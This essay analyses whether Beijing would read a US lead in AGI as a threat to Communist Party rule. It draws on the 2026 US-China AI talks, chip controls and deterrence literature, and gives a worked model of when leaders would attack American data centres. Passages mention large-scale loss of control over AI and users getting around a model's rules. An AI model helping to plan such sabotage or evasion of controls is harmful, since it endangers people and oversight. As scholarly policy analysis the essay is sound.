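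But some of the official alarm about AI may be meant to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng argued earlier, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, that this is partly why the central government presents AI as a security matter. The approach resembles using a military conflict to mobilise people at home, but without the conflict. Zeng also argued that the party's anxieties about technology and its own security made such language easier to adopt, so the fear may be real even where officials also find it useful.

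Zeng's finding about chatbots applies only partly to AGI. A chatbot threatens the party through its answers to Chinese users, and the party can block foreign services and license domestic ones. Blocking would not protect the party from an AGI used inside American data centres to design weapons or speed up research. The part of Zeng's finding about strategic competition is therefore more relevant to a US lead than the part about ideology. The two concerns could still overlap if an advanced foreign system became good enough at persuasion, or at getting past censors, to reach the Chinese public.

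### Domestic AI that the party cannot control

The 2023 measures apply to Chinese companies too, but they exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore build a far more powerful system for its own use without being subject to these content rules. This suggests that in 2023 regulators worried more about the content an AI system might produce than about the actions it might take.

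One story suggests that some officials did consider the larger danger. In a CNBC interview included in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, the AI scientist Max Tegmark described Elon Musk's meeting with senior Chinese officials in early 2023. Musk reportedly told them that if anyone built AGI in China, the superintelligence, rather than the Communist Party, would control the country. Tegmark said the remark got "a very strong reaction" and that China published its first AI regulations within a month.

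The story is weak evidence. Tegmark heard it from Musk, and neither the Chinese foreign ministry nor Musk's company Tesla had commented when CNBC published it. China had regulated recommendation algorithms and artificially generated video before 2023. The rules that followed ChatGPT's release mainly covered content, and regulators had plenty of reasons to write them without hearing from Musk.

Tegmark concluded that the party's desire to stay in control would give it an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China disagreed, telling CNBC that people had made similar predictions about the internet and that "they all proved to be false". She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology could do at home.

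The history of the internet supports Schaefer, since the party learned to censor it and to use it for surveillance. The party might also gain more from AGI than it did from the internet. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US company that makes the Claude models, authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and powerful AI could remove that limit. A party that no longer needed so many police officers and informers would have less reason to worry about their loyalty. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* describes the party's goal as AI that shares its ideology and strengthens its hold on power. All of this assumes that the party could control AGI. If it could not, AGI would be dangerous to the party whichever country built it.

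### A rival's power

The white paper's passages on political security do not mention AI. Elsewhere the government calls AI, quantum technology and biotechnology double-edged, and expects them to affect social stability and perhaps reshape "the international security landscape". It lists high-end chips and industrial software among the technologies where China must make breakthroughs, and says it has planned ahead for AI.

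Chinese leaders have repeatedly described AI as both an opportunity and a danger. At a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, Xi called it a strategic technology. At another in April 2025, he said that it brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and told officials to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. In November 2023 the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, issued a public warning about AI. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the ministry was worried about leaks of sensitive data and about hackers using AI in cyberattacks.

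The second of those concerns became more pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who complained that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic chose the quotation to support its case, and one analyst does not speak for the government. But the analyst was complaining about national weakness and did not mention ideology or the party.

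CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- a large-scale loss of control over AI systems
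- political effects that follow from the other changes

Stokes writes about the balance of power, but his list includes all three of the party's worries. Influence over information could spread foreign ideas, a loss of control could happen inside China, and growth and weapons would strengthen the United States as a rival. He also warns against assuming that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A government would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence without giving up too much, and might fail. If Chinese leaders share that view, they could see an American lead as a serious problem without expecting it to decide the rivalry.

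A rival's power threatens the country first, but it could also threaten the party, which bases its claim to rule partly on having made China strong. In the white paper, the government names four red lines in relations with the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and China's right to development. It promises a "resolute and strong counteraction" against any attempt to undermine China's right to development. The countermeasures it then describes, such as laws against foreign sanctions, are legal and economic rather than military.

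### Whether Beijing expects AGI

China's leaders are unlikely to fear an American lead in AGI unless they think AGI is possible and fairly close. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted instead to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke similarly wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the top leaders had not made it a national target. They saw no sign of a huge state project to build it.

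Chinese specialists also disagree about how to reach AGI. American Affairs describes one group that doubts larger language models will get there and prefers robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. This approach, called embodied AI, appears in the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The magazine suggests that the most influential view in practice is that AI, like electricity, is valuable because it can be used everywhere. American companies are investing far more in frontier AI. Four of them have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026).

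Official language is a poor guide to whether the party is pursuing AGI, because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing it, which foreign readers could easily take as a commitment to AGI. The newsletter High Capacity examined a Beijing city policy that uses the term and found that it hardly differed from discussions of ordinary AI. The city was offering the usual support for computing power, data and applications.

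High Capacity notes that many leading figures in China's private sector, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talk openly about pursuing AGI. Xi met Liang in 2025, so the idea has reached the top of the party. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all of them. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although it is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley.

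Stokes's view is probably closest to the present position. The more sceptical accounts draw mainly on plans and speeches from before the large advances of 2026, and leaders can change their minds faster than they rewrite a five-year plan. China's leaders could also fear an American advantage without believing in AGI, because a series of models that could break into Chinese computer networks would be alarming enough.

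### What Beijing hears from the United States

American writers often describe the AI contest in terms that fit the party's fears. A paper Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, the month Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing, presents it as a competition between democracies and the Chinese Communist Party. The company wants Washington to tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from evading them through foreign data centres and from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

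Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States is well ahead in AI, American AI runs much of the world economy, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing on trade, strategy and AI governance. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the party uses them for repression and hacking. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but believes they would go best if the United States were well ahead.

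The paper does not call for the party's overthrow. Anthropic says that its concern is with the party and that it does not wish to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. Many Western readers would find this reassuring, but party officials may not, because the doctrine of political security treats attempts to separate the party from the people as a hostile tactic. The government's white paper, published a year earlier, promised that no such attempt would succeed. It also objected to either country denying the other its right to development in order to keep its own lead, which is close to what Anthropic recommends.

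Anthropic is a private company that would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but policy researchers use similar language. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) urges the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" and warns of "surrendering humanity's technological future to a brutal authoritarian regime". A Chinese official who already believed that Washington wanted to end party rule would find plenty in such publications to support that belief.

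Stokes's report caused more alarm. He recommends a simulation in which officials would work out when and how the United States might try to prevent a Chinese AGI. He also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. At an online event, he said US agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include strikes on Chinese data centres. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, then carried an AI-generated entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*.

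That title goes further than Stokes, who proposed studying the question. American researchers already run exercises of this general kind. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants advise a simulated US government during a crisis over AGI. Stokes's CNAS report also recommends diplomatic channels with China. But Beijing would have reason to take even a hypothetical discussion of strikes seriously, since governments rehearse many of the operations they later carry out. China's army had been planning to shell Jinmen for months before it opened fire in 1958.

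Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that warnings meant to persuade Washington also reach China. It says that if China's leaders believed falling behind in AI would mean permanent subjugation, they would logically try either to catch up or to stop AI development altogether.

Chinese institutions have mostly responded in a calmer tone. A publication from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind. But it argues that AI safety should be on the agenda whenever the two countries' leaders meet, because accidents and misuse could cross borders. Editors at a Fudan University centre translated a report on the rivalry and highlighted its argument that both countries want to avoid futures in which they lose their "capacity for self-determination". Neither group writes about the party's survival, but the quoted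 phrase could cover it because official doctrine treats the survival of the party and the country as inseparable.

### The 2026 talks on AI

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI. The first discussion took place in New York on 20 September. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and the Americans sent Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Tariffs were on the same agenda. Beijing was treating AI at least partly as an economic matter, and its complaints about chip controls are economic too.

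Xi raised the subject himself at the White House four days later. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), citing China's official summary, reports that he offered to continue the dialogue and work with the United States to prevent the misuse of AI. He also wanted the technology to stay under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xi's phrase fits the fear that AI might escape the party's authority, since in China the humans in control would answer to the party. But American and European officials use the same words, and a country that is behind in AI has an interest in safeguards that would slow the one ahead.

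By 26 September the two governments had also agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

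Chinese officials did not adopt the new term consistently. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's English report, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he spoke only of a dialogue "on AI". He said China was willing to keep talking to Washington on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but the United Nations should be the main channel. In a UN process China could count on support from many developing countries, and its influence would depend less on how its models compared with American ones.

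## Whether a US lead in AGI would be read as a threat to party rule, and what would follow

At the end of 2026, the best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones, but probably by less than a year. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, reported in September that Western experts usually put the lead at about six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

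Test scores suggest an even smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 per cent behind in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 per cent. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) looked at 35 tests published by the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model beat one of OpenAI's models on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the tests, and the strongest American systems, such as Claude Mythos Preview, are not always public.

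Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut the American chip controls.

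Both methods became harder in November. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that foreign data centres supply to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could reach nine months. These forecasts date from the first days of the rule, and in the same week Zhipu released a smaller model that it says matches others up to four times its size.

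A lead of six or nine months in today's models is not a lead in AGI, and it might never matter much. If China reached each new capability half a year after the United States, it would seldom be at a serious disadvantage for long. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a small lead could grow much larger if advanced AI sped up the development of its successors. Beijing would also have reason to treat a lead that came partly from US chip controls as an act against China, as it treated India's border posts in 1962.

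### Four ways to interpret the lead

Chinese leaders could see an American AGI mainly as a danger to the country. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines this danger in five papers for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, Karl Mueller lists what enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: weapons that no rival can resist, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system. The first three would alarm any government in Beijing. Private ownership of the technology would make little difference, because Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

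James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks AGI is unlikely to threaten a nuclear-armed country's survival. To disarm China, the United States would have to find and destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons in an operation it could never rehearse. China could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and command networks cut off from the internet, or even hide weapons near American cities. Fearon argues that invading China would be too dangerous as long as it could destroy a few of those cities. Chinese leaders who accepted this argument would fear losing influence more than being conquered.

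Nuclear weapons protect the party less well than they protect the country. Beijing could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion, but hardly against an influence campaign that turned Chinese citizens against their government. Such a campaign, the fourth item on Mueller's list, is therefore the most direct threat to party rule. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted. He expects it to spread distrust and division instead, though the party also fears organised distrust.

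American technology leaders have also given the party reason to think they hope for political change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

An American lead in AGI might also make Xi worry about his own hold on power, even if the party itself were safe. If the lead pushed China to build AGI in a hurry, he would have to trust whoever ran the project. Fearon cites research on coups in which someone who controls advanced AI uses it as a perfectly loyal workforce.

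Beijing could also see the lead as a danger to both the country and the party. Official doctrine treats the two as inseparable, and Mao's colleagues discussed both dangers when US troops approached the Yalu. Officials would most likely describe an American AGI this way in public, whichever danger worried them more.

The remaining interpretation is that AI is mainly an economic problem. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of publishing models openly and charging little for them, so that people around the world adopt and improve them. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. If widespread use matters more than being first, China can tolerate being a few months behind. Mueller suggests that Beijing might even let the Americans reach AGI first, content to obtain the results through espionage and then put the technology to better use.

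| Interpretation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Danger to the country | Better protected nuclear forces and command networks, military talks about AI |
| Danger to party rule | New limits on foreign AI, security and propaganda officials in charge, demands that Washington respect China's political system |
| Both | Leaders privately connecting American AI with enemies at home |
| Economic problem | Trade officials in charge, cheap open models, bargaining over chips and tariffs |

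Beijing's conduct in 2026 fits the economic interpretation best, since a vice-premier and the commerce ministry handled the first talks on AI. But several of these signs can appear together, and the two governments also agreed that autumn to work on military crisis communications. Beijing would reveal more about its main concern if it had to choose between conflicting aims. If a Chinese company came close to AGI, a government that feared mainly for the country would help it go faster, while one that feared mainly for the party might stop the work until it was sure it could keep control. If Washington offered advanced chips in return for letting American chatbots operate in China, a government worried about growth or defence would be tempted, but one worried about political security would probably refuse.

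### What the earlier cases predict

China gave up territorial claims in return for help against internal enemies in Tibet and Xinjiang. An American lead in AGI would not by itself create such enemies, so a similar bargain would become likely only if something else did, such as mass unemployment caused by AI. Washington could still offer Beijing something of value. Fearon thinks both governments want to stop individuals and small groups from using AGI to make biological weapons, and each could help the other do it. To concentrate on the United States, Beijing might also settle disputes with third countries, as it did with its neighbours after Tiananmen.

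If the party mainly feared foreign ideas, it would probably block its citizens' access to them, as it did with ChatGPT. Blocking takes few resources and carries no risk of war, so Beijing could combine it with any other policy.

The theory of domestic mobilisation predicts that China would try to catch up faster and that its leaders would use the American lead to justify sacrifices. They would want people to know how far behind China was. In October, however, China Daily reported that the gap was the narrowest on record. The state could fund a large programme without frightening the public, but so far there is little sign of the kind of campaign that accompanied the Great Leap Forward.

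Under Fravel's theory, a general American lead in AGI would not be enough to make China use force, because China must be losing ground in a particular dispute. AGI could cause it to lose ground over Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders in conventional war, since attackers have to expose themselves while they advance. An invasion fleet would be very exposed. If he is right, AGI in American and Taiwanese hands would weaken China's military options over the island at a time when peaceful unification is also becoming less likely. Fearon adds that China could gain a temporary advantage if it were the first to use AGI to find and hit US forces in the western Pacific.

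Trouble at home would make any of this look more threatening. In 1962 China's leaders believed that Nehru was pushing forward on the disputed border because famine had weakened China. If chip controls tightened during serious unrest, their successors might likewise conclude that Washington was taking advantage of their weakness, and respond more harshly than they would in a calm year. The most familiar response would be larger military exercises around Taiwan.

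Only preventive war reasoning would explain a Chinese attack on American data centres. The attack would make a poor diversion, because sabotage works best when nobody knows who did it, and a secret operation cannot rally the public. Leaders who wanted to distract people would do better to start a public dispute over chips, similar to the short quarrels with Washington that Baggott Carter found.

### Where the comparison fails

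China could settle territorial disputes by dividing a mountain range with Burma or an island with Russia, but it cannot divide an American lead in AI in the same way, because that lead is largely knowledge and chips on US territory. The two governments could still agree to limit their training runs or share some of the technology. But each would then have to trust inspections of computers that can switch to a new task within minutes, so compliance would be harder to verify than with a border.

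It is also unclear at what point a lead would become intolerable. Chinese officers could count the new Indian posts on a map. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of what it can do are also often wrong. Kreps considers this long period of uncertainty the main danger because governments may misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Her fellow contributor Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety. Uncertainty could lead Beijing to wait until it was too late to act, or to mistake an impressive product for the beginning of American dominance.

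The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the closest precedent is China's ambush of Soviet troops on Zhenbao Island in 1969. Soviet threats later brought China back to talks. This suggests that Beijing might risk a small attack on a nuclear-armed rival and then become very cautious.

Distance also matters. Since 1949 China has fought on its own borders, in neighbouring countries and in nearby seas, but it has never bombed a target in North America. Striking a data centre in Texas would be new for China, even if it has often used force over territory.

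### When leaders who want only to keep power would attack

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what such leaders would have to believe before attacking, if they cared only about staying in office.

If the party's leaders wait, they lose power because of the American lead with probability *q*. If they attack, the war topples them with probability *w*. If they survive the war, there is still a probability *f* that the attack failed to stop the American programme, in which case they again face probability *q* of losing power.

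Their chance of keeping power is therefore 1 − *q* if they wait and (1 − *w*)(1 − *fq*) if they attack. The second number is larger when

*q* > *w* / (1 − *f*(1 − *w*)).

Suppose the war has a 20 per cent chance of toppling them and the attack has a 60 per cent chance of failing. They should then attack only if they think waiting carries more than about a 38 per cent risk of losing power (0.2 divided by 0.52). The table shows how this threshold changes.

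| Chance the attack fails | War topples them: 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

If the attack is certain to fail, the threshold is 1 and they should never attack. If it is certain to work, they only need to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of war.

The leaders have other choices besides waiting passively and attacking, such as trying to catch up. Suppose waiting passively carries a 50 per cent risk. With the original numbers, attacking carries a 44 per cent risk, so they would attack rather than wait passively. If trying to catch up cuts the risk of waiting to 30 per cent, it becomes the better choice. It would still be better than attacking first and catching up afterwards, which would carry a risk of about 34 per cent.

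This is a possible drawback of chip controls. They help the United States stay ahead, but they also make it harder for China to catch up and so raise *q*. That would matter only if Beijing's estimate were already near the threshold, and nobody outside the leadership knows whether it is. An offer from Washington to share some benefits of AGI would lower *q*.

The example probably makes attack look too attractive. It assumes that a failed attack leaves American intentions unchanged. If failure instead made Washington determined to remove the party, and certain to succeed, the threshold would rise from 0.38 to 0.68. The example also omits the option of attacking later, which makes waiting more valuable unless the targets are becoming harder to hit. It gives no weight to the people who would die, and leaders who also cared about the country would need a stronger reason to fight.

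The party and its leader might calculate differently. After a lost war, the party could blame the leader, replace him and remain in power, so *w* would be higher for him than for the party. But his colleagues might also blame him for letting the United States win the race, which would raise his *q*.

### The debate over preventive attack

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set off much of the current debate with *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Because each side could sabotage the other, neither could safely race ahead. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" and want governments to make it more stable.

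In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a reply from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney splits the deterrence argument into three steps. First, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Second, it must respond strongly enough to set American AI back by at least six months. Third, Washington must give way instead of escalating. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the previous steps hold, or about 25 per cent for all three.

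The 25 per cent covers the responses Delaney considers, which range from hacking and covert sabotage to missile strikes. Missile strikes are much less likely, so the chance of war is lower than 25 per cent. China's history gives some support for the idea that it would start small, but includes no attack so far from home. The 60 per cent figure for the second step therefore seems high, especially since hackers might struggle to cause a six-month delay.

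Delaney counts the party's fall from power as one way in which China could lose, and notes that Washington has sometimes overthrown governments that opposed it. This makes the essay more relevant to regime security than most of the literature. But it treats China as a single decision-maker, a simplification that Delaney considers fairly accurate. The essay therefore doesn't consider whether officials would dare tell Xi that an attack was likely to fail. After the purges they might not, and Xi's estimate of *f* could be much too low.

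Mueller emphasises that a preventive attack would happen only if AI gave leaders a motive and deterrence then failed. Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual capabilities. Mueller also doubts that Beijing would want to attack, since it might prefer to copy American work, or might not believe that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack, each of which changes one part of the worked example: protecting data centres raises the chance an attack fails, threatening retaliation makes war more dangerous for the attacker, and reassurance makes waiting safer. The methods can interfere with one another, because a well-protected American project looks more threatening to China, while a vulnerable one is easier to attack. Threats also work badly against sabotage that the United States cannot trace.

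The other RAND contributors disagree about how strong the temptation to strike first would be. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to do so if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting a government to use force to stop a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though that has become harder since the advances of 2026. Destroying the programme may be impossible, and fighting a nuclear power over research that looks harmless seems extreme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The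 three risks they identify are losing the race, starting a war, and people losing control of AI altogether. They find that China does not yet seem bent on racing, and recommend that Washington avoid provoking it.

Rendall and colleagues write about states, and Patell and Guest mostly about countries and their sovereignty. Mueller and Fearon mention threats to political systems but also treat governments largely as single actors. The distinction between state and party matters because the survival of each can call for different policies. In October 1950 Mao feared that American bombing would turn the Chinese public against his government. A party afraid of its own people today would have the same reason to avoid war, and it could protect itself from foreign influence with measures that would be useless against a foreign army.

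### Taiwan's chips as a motive

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those American AI companies depend on. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would therefore make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Advanced chips could make Taiwan more valuable to Beijing, just as Fravel expects oil to make other disputed land more valuable. However, the party already considers the island worth fighting for.

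China could slow American AI by blockading Taiwan or damaging its chip factories. The Chinese army has prepared for decades to fight over Taiwan, and neither action would require a direct strike on US soil. The November rule may have made such a move slightly less damaging for Beijing, because Chinese companies that already cannot get Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips would lose less if production stopped.

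Chips would probably not decide whether China attacked Taiwan. American companies would keep the chips they already had, so a blockade would slow their next generation of data centres more than their current work. Capturing the chip factories would probably not give China a working industry, because the factories rely on foreign machines, materials and engineers. A war over Taiwan could also do the party far more damage than being a few months behind in AI. Chips would more plausibly be an extra motive in a crisis that began for another reason, or a reason to attack sooner if leaders had already decided to attack.

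### Whether reassurance could work

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them, even if it could do so easily. This is difficult because a promise made today would have to bind a far more powerful United States, and because American leaders and their aims will change. Beijing might therefore doubt Washington's future intentions even if it believed its current ones.

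Many of the usual ways to show good faith fail here. Spending a large sum would not prove that Washington was peaceful, because a government that secretly planned to dominate China would be at least as willing to spend it. Such a government would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack. Patell and Guest prefer penalties that fall on the United States only if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if it cheated. But the chips would have to be worth more than whatever the United States could gain by cheating, and AGI might make that gain enormous.

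Their less ambitious proposals include having developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert operations. China would struggle to verify that the United States had no secret models without these limits, and users often find ways around a model's rules. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. They are more hopeful if China is unsure whether American dominance is possible, because reassurance then only has to make an attack look worse than waiting. In the worked example, lowering *q* from 0.45 to 0.35 would be enough.

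A promise not to attack China would only partly answer the party's fear of losing power. It would help against invasion, a disarming strike or the destruction of the economy, any of which could also bring down the government. But the party also fears being replaced while China itself survives intact. To address that fear, the promise would have to cover attempts to change the government. Delaney suggests something similar when considering a rule that would stop American models from helping to overthrow foreign governments.

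The proposal on covert operations comes closest to addressing the party's concern. US law defines covert action as secret activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees of Congress, but exceptions can keep most members uninformed for long periods. Removing these exceptions would make a secret campaign against the party harder to run. It might not reassure Beijing much, though, because Congress has often been more hostile to China than the president has. In 1995, for example, Congress voted almost unanimously for the visa that led to the missile tests.

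Washington also cannot promise to stop American companies, journalists and Chinese exiles from influencing China. The party regards such influence as part of "peaceful evolution", so it might see a threat even if the US government did nothing. A promise to keep American models from criticising the party would be more valuable to it, but no American government could easily make that promise without violating its own principles of free speech.

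The 1962 assurance in Warsaw worked partly because it concerned only one possible invasion. A modern equivalent might include US promises not to use AI against China's nuclear command systems and not to run government influence campaigns inside China. The first would mainly protect the country, and the second would mainly protect the party. Beijing would struggle to verify either promise, and neither would cover a persuasive American model that Chinese citizens found and used on their own.
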